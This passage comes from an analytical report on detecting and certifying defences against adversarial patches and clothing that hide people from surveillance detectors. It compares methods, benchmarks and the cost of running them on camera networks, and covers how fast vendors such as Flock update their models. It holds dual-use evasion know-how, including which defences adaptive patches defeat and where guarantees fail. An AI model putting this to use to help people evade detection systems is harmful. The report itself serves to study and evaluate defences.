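The team then altered the same 50 patches to lower their Grad-CAM scores while preserving their effect on YOLO, and 28 of them got past the filter. A signature can therefore catch patches the vendor has never seen if they were made by the same method, but a designer who knows the signature can often remove it. Each original patch took about six hours to make on the team's server, so designing a new one was not a large obstacle.

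### Comparing part of the image with the whole

Liang and colleagues' other method needs no signature. In an ordinary photo, a detector that detects someone from their head and shoulders should still detect them when it processes the whole body. If the person wears a patch, the detector may find them in part of the image but miss them once the patch is included.

The program divides the image into 361 blocks and starts with the one most likely to show a person. It then adds neighbouring blocks, running the detector after each addition. It chooses the blocks most likely to contain a person until the detector finds someone, then moves towards the most complex blocks, where a patch is most likely to be. If the detector then loses the person, the program reports an attack and gives the person's last known position.

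In an invented example with a threshold of 0.25, the detector scores a head at 0.6 and the head and shoulders at 0.8, but the score falls to 0.1 when the region also includes a patch on the chest. With a plain shirt, the score would have stayed high.

This method caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the 50 that the team had altered to hide the signature. Without any adjustment, it also caught all 20 images of people in adversarial T-shirts designed by another team. It raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary images, although a sample that small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The repeated detector runs took about 1.5 seconds per image, so Liang and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of frames. This could still catch someone who stays in view for several seconds.

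The method works only if the detector can still recognise some part of the person once the pattern is erased. Adversarial clothing covers most of the body, although Liang and colleagues thought that a patch covering the face or most of the body would usually be "meaningless and weird". A visible face might be enough, but the detector might find nothing to recognise in a person filmed from behind in a hooded top. The researchers tested the method on altered patches but not on patches designed to defeat it, so their results don't show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

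### How an entropy filter works

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, search for areas with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. If p is the share of pixels with a given shade, then

entropy = − sum over all shades of p × log₂(p)

Suppose a program moves a small window of 16 pixels across an image and treats any window above 2.5 bits as suspicious.

| What the window shows | Shades in the window | Entropy |
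|---|---|---|
| Plain wall | One shade | 0 bits |
| Grey jacket | Two shades, 8 pixels each | 1 bit |
| Adversarial patch | 16 different shades | 4 bits |
| Busy holiday shirt | Eight shades, 2 pixels each | 3 bits |
| Adversarial pattern with large flat areas | 12 pixels of one shade, 4 of another | 0.8 bits |

The program flags the patch but not the wall or the jacket. It also flags the harmless holiday shirt and misses the adversarial pattern with flat areas. Raising the threshold to 3.5 bits would stop it flagging the shirt, but it would then miss any adversarial pattern that scored 3 bits. No single threshold can separate harmless clothes from harmful ones if their entropy ranges overlap. *Saliuitl* (2025), a paper on another patch defence, lists reliance on fixed thresholds as a major shortcoming of earlier methods.

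As *SpaNN* (2025) outlines it, Jedi sets an entropy threshold using statistics from clean images and discards everything below it. An autoencoder, a network that here learns to complete partial shapes, then turns the scattered high-entropy spots into a solid region. Jedi fills this region using the surrounding pixels and runs the detector on both the original and the repaired image. The version that raises alerts reports an attack only if the two results differ, so masking a harmless shirt causes no alarm if the detector still finds the wearer.

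Jedi examines only the image, so it can work with existing models without retraining (*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, 2025). Tarchoun and colleagues report that it detects 90% of patches on average and reverses up to 94% of successful attacks. They also found that patches designed to look natural have high entropy, which suggests that a designer cannot easily make an effective low-entropy patch.

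### Training a program to find patches

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence, SAC, that uses a segmenter, a network that decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a patch. The segmenter first learns from 55,000 images containing patches optimised against a general object detector, a Faster R-CNN. It then learns from attacks on the segmenter itself, a form of adversarial training. The first stage took three hours on one graphics card and the second up to eight hours on ten, so a vendor could repeat the process quickly.

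An attack may still hide part of a patch from the segmenter, so SAC completes the shape. Suppose the true patch is a square of 100 pixels, and the segmenter marks 85 of them plus three pixels outside the square. It has made 18 mistakes, or 18% of the patch's area. If the program allows for 20%, it considers every possible square of that size and masks all those that differ from the segmenter's output by 20 pixels or fewer. The true square is among them, so the mask must cover the whole patch. In general,

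if mistakes ÷ area of the patch ≤ tolerance, the final mask covers the entire patch

The guarantee does not apply if the segmenter finds only 60 of the 100 pixels. It also depends on knowing the patch's shape and possible sizes, and Liu and colleagues used squares. For other shapes, SAC combines the completed mask with whatever the segmenter marked, without a guarantee. The guarantee therefore does not cover a shirt, which has no fixed shape because it folds as its wearer moves.

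On ordinary photos of many kinds of objects, Faster R-CNN had an average precision (AP) of 49.0%, with or without SAC. Patches of 100 by 100 pixels reduced this to 14.4%, and SAC restored it to 45.0%.

*PatchZero*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, also classifies each pixel but fills the patch with the average colour of the training images. They first train the patch finder on attacks against the detector alone, then on attacks that target both the detector and the patch finder and change after every training step. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN on another collection of photos, under a stricter measure than Liu and colleagues used.

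| Images and defence | AP |
|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 49.2% |
| Patch, no defence | 6.5% |
| Patch, PatchZero | 41.5% |
| Patch designed against both programs, PatchZero | 35.1% |
| Patch, perfect mask | 43.0% |

Xu and colleagues argue that the patch finder became robust after enough rounds of training, even though an attacker who moves last might be expected always to win. The 35.1% figure partly supports this. However, the patches were digital, sat at random positions and could change each pixel by no more than 30% of the brightness range. A clothing designer has more freedom to choose colours but must make the pattern work on moving cloth.

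NAPGuard, by Zheng and colleagues, focuses on detecting patches that look natural, such as a picture of a dog. Its training emphasises the features that make patches harmful, and in use it suppresses features that also occur in natural images. It does worse on irregular shapes because it draws a rectangular box around each patch and was trained only on rectangular ones.

### Finding patches without examples

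Some methods need no examples of patches, so a vendor could install them before anyone designs a particular garment. One of these, PAD, looks for areas that don't seem to belong in the image. It uses mutual information to measure how much each area has in common with its surroundings, and it checks whether areas respond differently to image compression. It then marks the suspicious area with Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects.

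Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For two neighbouring areas X and Y,

mutual information = sum over all pairs of shades of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

If the two areas are each equally likely to be dark or light and always match, the result is 1 bit. If they are unrelated, it is 0.

Compression may be a weaker clue for clothes than for patches pasted into a digital image, because a camera compresses the garment and its surroundings together. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD did worse than several methods it had beaten on digital images. Its masks often marked people as patches.

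*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for small computers inside or near cameras. It divides the image into overlapping pieces, 50 pixels wide in the recommended setting, and calculates the mutual information between each piece and its neighbours. A program called an isolation forest then repeatedly splits the pieces into smaller groups. Unusual pieces take fewer splits to isolate, so PatchBlock treats the first 1% or so to be isolated as suspicious. It simplifies these pieces, keeping 85–90% of their information, instead of painting them a single colour.

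Chattopadhyay and colleagues found unusually high mutual information where a patch was present, while PAD searches for areas that are unusually independent of their surroundings. The calculations differ, but the contrast suggests that researchers have not settled on one statistical sign of a patch.

PatchBlock relies on the pattern occupying a small, unusual part of the image. A patterned outfit close to the camera could fill far more than 1% of it, and several people in the same outfit would make the pattern less unusual. The researchers tested person detection only with the 2019 patch and ran no adaptive attack. On one set of photos, PatchBlock raised YOLOv4's performance from 14.28% to 92.86%, but these figures are close to 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have been very small.

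PatchBlock took 0.33 seconds per image on a powerful laptop and 1.38 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI models. The researchers consider this feasible for real-time use, but the Jetson would process less than one image per second. That may be enough to check occasional frames, though not every frame of ordinary video.

### A common test of the defences

Research teams usually test their own defence on patches and detectors they choose, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences on the same images. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, including several versions of YOLO, to make 94 kinds of patch. They pasted each kind onto 1,000 photos, which gave 94,000 images. For attacks meant to hide people, they put a patch on every person.

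The table gives AP for nine of the defences, averaged over the detectors. The "lowest" column gives each defence's worst result across the combinations of detector and attack. NutNet, which led the ranking, is trained to reconstruct ordinary image content and masks areas it reconstructs badly. LGS searches for abrupt changes between pixels, and Zmask searches for unusually strong signals inside the detector. DIFFender uses an image generator to find and repair patches. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the list of objects that YOLO can recognise.

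| Defence | Average AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | AP on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | not reported | 92.70% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
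| Zmask | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

All nine helped considerably on average, and the best three were almost equal. NutNet has the best worst-case result, but it also lowers AP on ordinary images by more than three percentage points because it sometimes masks the background. SAC and NAPGuard barely affect ordinary images, which could matter more than a higher score on patches to an operator who rarely encounters adversarial clothing.

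SAC was the fastest defence, at 44 milliseconds per image. NutNet took 71 milliseconds and PAD about 30 seconds. A camera recording 25 frames per second produces a new image every 40 milliseconds, so even SAC would fall slightly behind on the test hardware. PAD would need more than 12 hours to process every frame of a one-minute video. An investigator could still use it on a few frames of stored footage.

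Jedi's result here is much less impressive than the 90% detection rate its designers reported. The two tests used different images and measured different things, so the results do not directly conflict. Still, someone choosing a defence from the published claims alone could overestimate Jedi.

### Why accuracy at finding patches can mislead

Some researchers judge a defence by how accurately it locates the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that this accuracy is a poor guide to whether the detector then finds the person. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, with only average accuracy, left the fewest people hidden from the detector.

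The usual score divides the area where the mask and the patch overlap by the total area the two cover. Suppose a patch has 1,000 pixels. The first defence masks the whole patch plus 1,000 pixels of wall, so it scores 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%. The second masks 700 pixels of the patch and nothing else, so it scores 70%. The first defence scores lower even though it removes the whole attack and does little harm, while the second leaves 300 adversarial pixels for the detector to process.

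The benchmark's results show a similar difference for the repeating texture that Hu, Huang and colleagues designed for clothes. With NAPGuard, the masks had an overlap score of 49.23% and the detectors had an AP of 68.20%. With PAD, the overlap score was only 21.38%, but the AP was 72.78%. Customers therefore could not infer how many people a vendor's software finds from how well it is advertised to find patches.

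Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove. SAC did not help against a patch resembling a dog, with an AP of 73.47% compared with 73.48% without a defence. Earlier researchers thought such patches were hard to find because they contain less fine, rapidly changing detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in that detail and attribute the difficulty to the patches' overall appearance, which differs from that of the patches used to train the defences.

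The same figures show that the natural-looking patches were more likely to escape the defence but less likely to hide the person in the first place. Without any defence, AP was above 70% for the two natural-looking attacks but between 34% and 44% for three attacks with more obvious patterns.

### Attacks designed against the defence

The patches in the main ranking were designed to fool only the detector. When Zheng and colleagues designed patches to defeat the defence as well, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained relatively robust. LGS was easier to defeat because it depends on abrupt changes between pixels, and a designer could make the patch smoother. Jedi and Zmask were harder to defeat because removing high entropy or strong internal signals to evade them also made the patches less effective.

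PAD's result deserves some caution because the researchers could not calculate gradients through its segmentation model, and instead made patches that resembled their surroundings. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed for image classifiers that a defence can appear strong merely because the usual attack cannot calculate gradients, so a better attack on PAD might succeed. DIFFender's result is similarly uncertain because its resistance comes partly from random steps that make attacks harder to optimise.

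Jedi did relatively well against patches, but all four of Zhang and colleagues' printed outfits defeated it in most frames. Zheng and colleagues left testing patterns on clothes for future work, so their ranking may not hold for a shirt and trousers.

### Patches unlike those in training

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured more directly how well patch finders detect new designs. They applied ten patches to photos from two collections. They trained each patch finder on ordinary images and images containing one of the patches, then tested whether it could tell if other images contained a patch.

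When tested on the same patch used in training, the best program was right about 99% of the time. On the other nine patches, that program did much worse, and a different one did best, averaging 79.9% accuracy on one collection and 76.9% on the other. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches can give a "false sense of security".

The researchers also tested the programs on images with random noise, somewhat like the grain in a dark video. The three kinds of noise were absent from the training images and lowered the best program's accuracy on unfamiliar patches by another five or six percentage points. A finder that works in daylight might therefore need separate testing at night.

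A vendor could get better results because it would train on more than one pattern. Some patches were also more useful for training than others, and the best one gave an accuracy of about 85% on unfamiliar designs. But these patches came from attacks on image classifiers, and nobody was wearing them. The accuracy figures also combine missed patches with false alarms, and false alarms matter greatly when most people on camera wear ordinary clothes.

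### What remains of the person

Finding and erasing the pattern doesn't help if the person is erased with it. Suppose someone's body fills 7,000 square centimetres of a camera's view. A patch 40 centimetres square covers 1,600 square centimetres, or about 23% of the body, so the head, arms and legs are still visible after the software masks it. A long-sleeved shirt and trousers might cover 85%, and masking them would leave only the head, hands and shoes. If the person is 100 pixels tall in the image, the head is about 13 pixels high, which leaves little for a detector to recognise.

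Zheng and colleagues found this conflict even with patches. Their defences located large patches more easily than small ones, but the detectors had more trouble finding people who wore the large ones. Xu and colleagues also list failures in which PatchZero found the patch correctly but its mask hid the object underneath. In their detection test, even with a perfect mask, AP was about six percentage points lower than on images without patches. The patches were placed at random, so the loss could well be greater for a pattern that always covers the person.

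Changing what fills the erased area does not seem to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that black worked better than grey and that reconstructing the missing area had mixed results, but the choice made little difference overall. Liang and colleagues had found grey better than black or white for their method. A more realistic reconstruction could even make matters worse, because software that replaces a patterned outfit with a realistic image of the wall behind it also removes the wearer from the picture.

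The software could treat the pattern as evidence that someone is there, instead of erasing it and searching for a person in what is left. Liu and colleagues suggest using SAC's mask to raise an alert, and Ad-YOLO already gives patches their own label. This suits large garments better than masking does, because a pattern in the shape of a shirt and trousers is a strong clue that someone is wearing it. The clothing would then give its wearer away, but harmless busy prints can cause false alarms here too.

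A cautious operator could run the detector on both the original and the masked image and log anyone it finds in either. Wrongly masking a holiday shirt would then not hide its wearer. The detector would still miss someone whose outfit prevents detection in the original image and, once masked, leaves too little of the body visible.

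## What certified defences guarantee and what they would cost on camera networks

All the defences described so far can fail against a pattern nobody has tried yet. A certificate guarantees that, for one person in one image, no patch up to a given size can stop the software from detecting that person. The guarantee holds regardless of who designs the patch, when they design it, or how much they know about the model.

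Within those limits, every permitted pattern in the garment game would have an evasion rate of zero on that image, so it would not matter who moves last. The evader would gain nothing from seeing the model first, and a long response lag would do no harm because the vendor would not have to respond to new designs.

Researchers measure such a defence by its certified recall, the share of objects in a set of test images for which the proof works. If the images show 1,000 people and the proof works for 180 of them, certified recall is 18%. The other 820 may still be hard to hide, because the lack of a proof means only that some patch might work. The calculation requires images in which someone has marked each person's true position, so an operator can run the defence on live video but cannot tell which people the guarantee covers.

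### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified defence for object detectors. The defence makes 2,000 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, filters the noise and runs an ordinary detector on every copy. It then takes the median of each box coordinate, which changes little if a few copies give extreme results.

Suppose the median position of the left edge of a person's box is pixel 100. An attacker who changes the image slightly also changes every noisy copy slightly. The random noise is so much stronger than the attacker's change that the new copies closely resemble another random sample of the old ones. The share of copies that place the edge to the left of any given point can therefore change only by a limited amount. If ε is the largest permitted change and σ is the strength of the noise, the median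 after an attack must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles are at pixels 96 and 105, no permitted attack can move the median edge outside that range. Similar ranges for the other three edges give the worst box an attacker could cause. The certificate holds if that box still overlaps the true one by at least half and the label stays the same. Because 2,000 copies only estimate the percentiles, the researchers widened each range until they had 99.999% confidence in it.

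The method lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) on ordinary photos from 48.66% to 32.04%, and it could guarantee an AP of only 4.18% under attack. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed figure is far too low for real use. The detector may be more robust than the guarantee, since an actual attack within the certified limit reduced recall by only 1.1%.

The guarantee does not cover adversarial clothing, because clothing changes the image by more than the limit, ε. The change is measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, turning a single pixel from black to white in all three colour channels gives √3, or about 1.73. That is nearly five times the limit, and a printed patch changes thousands of pixels.

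### DetectorGuard

A proof about patches has to allow for large changes in a small area of the image. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) does this by running two programs on each image. An ordinary detector draws boxes around objects, while a second program estimates roughly where objects are. If the second program finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. A patch therefore has to defeat both programs to hide someone.

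The second program is an image classifier adapted to resist patches. Each of its measurements uses only a small square of the image, so a patch can affect only those measurements whose squares touch it. For a patch p pixels wide, squares r pixels wide and a spacing of s pixels between them,

measurements affected in each row = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

In the main tests, the patch was 32 pixels wide, the squares were 33 pixels wide and the spacing was about 8 pixels, so the patch could affect an 8-by-8 block of measurements, or 64 of the 2,304 in the image. The program also replaces negative evidence with zero, so a patch meant to hide someone can at most erase the positive evidence in those 64 places.

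To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal erased the evidence that a patch of a given size could affect and checked whether enough remained to trigger an alert. They repeated this for every possible position of the patch. If enough evidence always remains, no patch of that size can hide the object without triggering an alert.

Classifiers of this kind are less accurate than ordinary ones, but DetectorGuard avoids most of the loss by keeping the ordinary detector's result whenever it finds something that the second program misses. With YOLOv4 on the PASCAL VOC photo collection, AP fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%. Certified recall was only 7.5% for patches placed on the object, as clothing would be, even though the patch covered just 0.6% of the image. Certified recall was higher for large objects. For dogs, it was about 60% against patches near the animal but not on it.

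DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as ordinary detection on one graphics card, or about the same time if its two programs run on separate cards. False alerts are a bigger problem, since the YOLOv4 version raised them on 4.0% of ordinary images. At that rate, a camera recording five frames a second would raise a false alert every five seconds on average, and a network of 10,000 such cameras would raise 2,000 a second. The alerts would probably come in bursts, because consecutive frames look alike, but there would still be too many for any control room to handle.

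### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alerts. The program draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, once with each side masked. With k lines in each direction, this makes 4k masked copies. The default is 30 lines in each direction, so the detector runs on 120 masked copies and once on the original image.

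If someone has a patch on their chest, one of the horizontal lines will pass just below it. When the program masks everything above that line, the patch disappears and the person's legs remain. The patch's design therefore cannot affect whether the detector recognises a person from the legs in this copy. Other lines remove patches in other positions, and the program does not need information about a patch's location, size or shape.

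The program then has to merge the boxes, since it may find the same person in dozens of copies. It drops a box from a masked copy if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker can influence the full-image boxes and might try to create one that replaces the correct box. But a box that covers most of the correct one must usually cover part of the person too. The share of the person it covers is more than

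(0.6 × area of the masked-copy box − part of that box outside the person) / area of the person

Suppose the person fills 7,000 pixels and the box around their legs fills 3,000, all inside the person's true box. Any box that replaces the leg box must cover more than 1,800 / 7,000, or about 26%, of the person. If 2,000 of the 3,000 pixels were outside the true box, the result would be negative and there would be no guarantee. The program combines the remaining boxes into larger ones, which cannot reduce how much of the person they cover.

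Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC, using the same detector and a square patch that covered 1% of the image.

| Measure | No defence | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP on ordinary photos | 94.3% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| Certified recall, patch far from the object | none | 32.7% | 61.9% |
| Certified recall, patch near the object | none | 25.1% | 49.8% |
| Certified recall, patch on the object | none | 12.0% | 21.5% |

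Only the last row applies to clothing. ObjectSeeker's figure for patches on the object was only about 10% on a dataset of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

These percentages probably understate the protection against a small print on a shirt, which is a weaker attack because it stays in one place on the chest. The percentages count only objects that no patch can hide in any position, including over the face, and with any colours, including those a printer can't reproduce.

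However, the standard for a successful detection is also weak, because a box only has to touch some part of the object. When Xiang and colleagues averaged their results over increasingly strict standards, certified recall for patches on the object was 4.35%. The weaker standard may be enough for an alarm in an empty corridor. In a crowd, the box that counts as detecting the wearer could mostly surround the person next to them, and the software would log one person instead of two.

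### Why a full garment defeats the proof

ObjectSeeker's guarantee depends on cropping the image along a line that cuts out the whole pattern but keeps enough of the person to detect. If the person wears a patterned shirt and trousers, only the head or the shoes can remain. In an image 416 pixels high, 30 horizontal lines are about 13 pixels apart, roughly the height of a distant person's head, so the nearest usable line might keep only a few pixels of the head. The guarantee could still hold at a doorway, where the camera sees a large, uncovered head, if the detector can recognise a person from the head alone.

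A limit expressed as a share of the image also lets a patch cover more of a distant person than a near one. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, 1% is a square about 42 pixels wide. That square covers about 11% of the box around a person if the box is 200 pixels tall and 80 wide, but 43% if both dimensions are halved. If patterned clothes filled 60% of the larger box, they would cover 5.5% of the image, far more than the patch in the main tests. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall for patches on the object fell steadily as they enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image.

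The proof also assumes only one patch. If two people wear patterns, a mask that covers one may leave the other visible, and the visible pattern can then affect the detector's output for that masked copy of the image. The operator could therefore lose the guarantee for one wearer when another walks into view.

Xiang and colleagues tried to defend against two patches by combining masks in pairs. Their 40 masks can form up to 820 pairs. In a test on 200 images, with each patch covering 0.5% of the image, certified recall was 5.1% for patches on the object. A third patch would require up to 11,480 combinations, so the computation rises steeply with each extra patch.

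ObjectSeeker also performs worse in practice when an image contains several patches. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly in tests with patches meant to hide people, because most of the images contained more than one patch.

### The computing bill for 10,000 cameras

Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras and analyses five frames a second from each. Ordinary detection takes 50,000 detector runs a second. If ObjectSeeker makes 60 masked copies of each frame, using 15 lines in each direction, it adds 3 million runs a second.

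Xiang and colleagues' fastest set-up processed 25 frames a second on eight graphics cards, with 40 masked copies of each frame and images reduced to 640 pixels. Counting the original frame, that is 41 × 25 / 8, or about 128 detector runs a second on each card. At this speed, the city would need about 390 cards for ordinary detection and 24,000 for ObjectSeeker. If a card costs $1,000 a year including electricity (an invented figure), the yearly bill per camera rises from $39 to about $2,400.

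Newer cards would reduce both bills, but ObjectSeeker would still need 61 times as many detector runs. Cameras that analyse video on their own chips would need that much more computing power or have to send the video elsewhere. Median smoothing would need far more cards, about 780,000, to handle 100 million runs a second.

Operators could reduce the computation needed by accepting a weaker defence. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a trade-off between certified robustness, accuracy on ordinary images and computation, and gives designers settings to adjust it. ObjectSeeker has similar settings. Reducing its images from 1,280 to 640 pixels made it three times as fast and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, apparently for patches far from the object. At 320 pixels, recall fell to 41.2%. Shrinking images would probably lower recall more on a street, where many people are already only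 a few dozen pixels tall.

### Checking only some of the video

The operator could also run ordinary detection on every frame and use ObjectSeeker on only a few. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

| Where the operator uses ObjectSeeker | Detector runs per second | Graphics cards | Invented yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50,000 | 390 | $0.4 million |
| Every frame | 3,050,000 | 24,000 | $24 million |
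| One frame in 25 | 170,000 | 1,300 | $1.3 million |
| Every frame from 200 cameras | 110,000 | 860 | $0.9 million |
| The 2% of frames that look suspicious | 110,000, plus screening | 860, plus screening | $0.9 million, plus screening |

Checking one frame in 25 means one check every five seconds, and the guarantee covers only the frames checked. Someone who crosses the picture in three seconds has a 60% chance of appearing in a checked frame, while someone who stays for 20 seconds appears in four. If the proof works for 20% of frames and the frames are independent, it covers at least one of the four 59% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a person who is hard to certify in one frame is likely to be hard to certify in the next.

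Running a certified defence on only 200 of 10,000 cameras keeps the full guarantee at those 200 and gives none at the rest. This suits guarded entrances, where people come close to the camera and fill more of the picture, but it does little to help police follow someone across a city.

Running ObjectSeeker only on suspicious frames largely removes its guarantee, although it looks like the most efficient option. An uncertified patch finder has to select those frames, and if it misses a pattern, ObjectSeeker never checks that frame.

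DetectorGuard could choose which frames ObjectSeeker checks without invalidating the proof, because its alerts are certified. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it raised false alerts on 5.2% of ordinary images. If each DetectorGuard check takes as much computation as two detector runs, the combined system would need about 256,000 runs a second, or 2,000 cards. That is about a twelfth of what ObjectSeeker would need to check every frame. But the combined guarantee would cover only people for whom both proofs hold, and DetectorGuard's certified recall for patches on the object was 12.0%.

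Checking stored video takes much less computation, because an investigator usually needs only a small part of it. An hour from one camera contains 18,000 frames, and a single card could process 60 masked copies of each in about two hours and 23 minutes. Xiang and colleagues suggest using ObjectSeeker on recordings when security matters. The investigator would still have no guarantee of finding someone in a full patterned outfit.

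### Newer methods and commercial use

Much of the recent research certifies the labels given to an image, which is easier than locating every person in it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), for example, certifies classifiers that list the kinds of object in a picture. This guarantee could protect an alarm in an empty building, but it would be of little use in a busy square, where the label "person" is correct even if the software misses the wearer.

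Other methods guarantee only a warning that a harmful patch is present. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this guarantee to images that earlier methods could not certify, either because the model had misclassified them or because it gave different answers for different masked copies. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that systems which only warn often have to use a fallback. On a camera network, the fallback would probably be a guard, who would face the same large number of alerts as with DetectorGuard.

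*CertMask* (2025) is an attempt to find masks with theoretically optimal coverage, which might reduce the number of detector runs if the method can be adapted to person detection. *MRCert* (2026) is a step towards certifying images that already contain a patch. Operators would need such certification to know which detections on live video they could rely on.

The DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker papers do not name any surveillance vendor that uses these defences. The code for both is public, so a vendor could test them on its own detector. However, a vendor worried about full garments has more reason to try adversarial training, which offers no proof of robustness but adds no computation per frame.

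## How often deployed camera models change

A hardened model helps an operator only after it has replaced the old one wherever the software processes the video. Training is a small part of the response lag. Even PBCAT's adversarial training took less than two days, while the rest could last weeks or years.

### From a published design to an updated camera

To counter an adversarial design, the vendor has to notice it, collect or simulate images of it, retrain the model, check that the new model still works on ordinary video, and then release and install the update. If these steps happen one after another, the response lag is the total time they take. If the vendor never completes one of them, the lag continues indefinitely.

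Vendors may find it hard to notice a design, because a pattern that works leaves little trace in their own data. Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles for police and other customers across the United States. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen, whose pattern hid a car from one of these cameras in August 2026, says the camera saves a photo only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. If he is right, the saved photos that Flock could use for training don't include the cars that a pattern hides. Flock would have to learn of the pattern from the news, a research paper or a shop.

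Failed attempts can give the vendor pictures of the pattern. Carscoops reports that the camera still detected the car until the wrap covered its windows as well as its body, so Flock may have received such pictures from its own camera.

Someone then has to mark the correct boxes on the training images. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that Flock uses workers in the Philippines to review and classify footage for its models. These workers could also label images of a new garment. A vendor that simulates the garment on a computer can skip the labelling, because the program that places the figure in the picture already has its position.

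Testing the new model on ordinary video could easily take longer than training it. The vendor has good reason not to hurry, because a fault in the new model could affect everyone the cameras film, including at night, in rain and in crowds, while the old model's fault helps a few people in patterned clothes.

Lowering the confidence threshold is faster because it requires no retraining. If Swearingen's figure is right, lowering it from 75% to 50% would catch a car whose wrap reduces its score to 60%, but not one whose wrap reduces it to 40%. The camera would also take more photos of things that aren't vehicles.

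### Where the model runs

If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor can replace it for every customer at once. Flock's handling of other changes suggests that a vendor may still leave the decision to customers. About 3% of its police customers had declined to turn on multi-factor authentication before an update in August 2026 made it compulsory, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*. In the same month, Flock began recommending that police keep licence-plate data for seven days instead of 30, but existing customers can keep their current period, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*. Neither change concerns detection, though shorter retention would leave less data for a later model to search.

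If the model runs on the operator's own server, the vendor supplies the new version and the operator decides when to install it. An operator whose other software depends on the model may want to test the two together first. Some operators will put off the update for months, especially if the cameras seem to be working.

If the model runs on the camera, every camera has to receive the new version. HiddenLayer's *AI'll Be Watching You* describes one such device, the Wyze Cam, a cheap home security camera that detects people on the device itself. The new model also has to fit the camera's chip. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) compares the processor in a Flock camera to a midrange smartphone's. Adversarial training doesn't necessarily make a model slower, but if a vendor needed a larger network to make the training work, that network might not run on its older cameras.

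A single product can combine these routes. In September 2026, hackers took down a Flock camera from above a road and copied most of its storage. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that software on the device detects people, vehicles, licence plates and bicycles. WIRED journalists ran the recovered models on test footage, and the models detected a person in a selfie, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*. This confirms that the detection models are on the camera.

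The camera crops the objects it finds and sends the crops to Flock along with the original images. Flock's servers then read the plate and work out the vehicle's colour, make and model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials*. Cox writes only that the servers "presumably" read the plate.

This division could help an evader. Flock can probably improve the models on its servers at any time, but those models can analyze only the pictures that cameras send. If a camera sends only pictures in which its own detector has found something, a pattern that defeats that detector will keep working until Flock updates the detector.

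### A contract that requires four updates a year

*Technické podklady pro výběrové řízení* is a technical specification by CENDIS, a Czech public body, for software that reads licence plates and identifies vehicle types on its mobile cameras. The supplier must deliver at least four updates a year. The provisional period is June 2025 to December 2029, which would mean about 18 updates at that rate.

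The recognition software runs on a rugged tablet near the camera, inside the customer's own application. This is a small-scale version of the operator's-server route, where integrating new software often causes delays. To reduce them, the specification requires the supplier either to make the new software fully compatible with the customer's application or to give full support for integrating it. A customer with such a contract would have a regular opportunity to install a hardened model, if the supplier had made one.

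The contract's accuracy requirements give the supplier no reason to make an update that counters adversarial patterns. At release, each update must read plate characters and identify the issuing country with at least 99.5% accuracy each, and classify vehicles by category with at least 99% accuracy. CENDIS bases these figures on 5,000 vehicles filmed in daylight and 500 at night, in the usual mix for Czech motorways. Such a sample would probably contain no vehicle with an adversarial pattern. Even if it contained 55 and the software misclassified them all, the update would still reach 99% if it classified the rest correctly.

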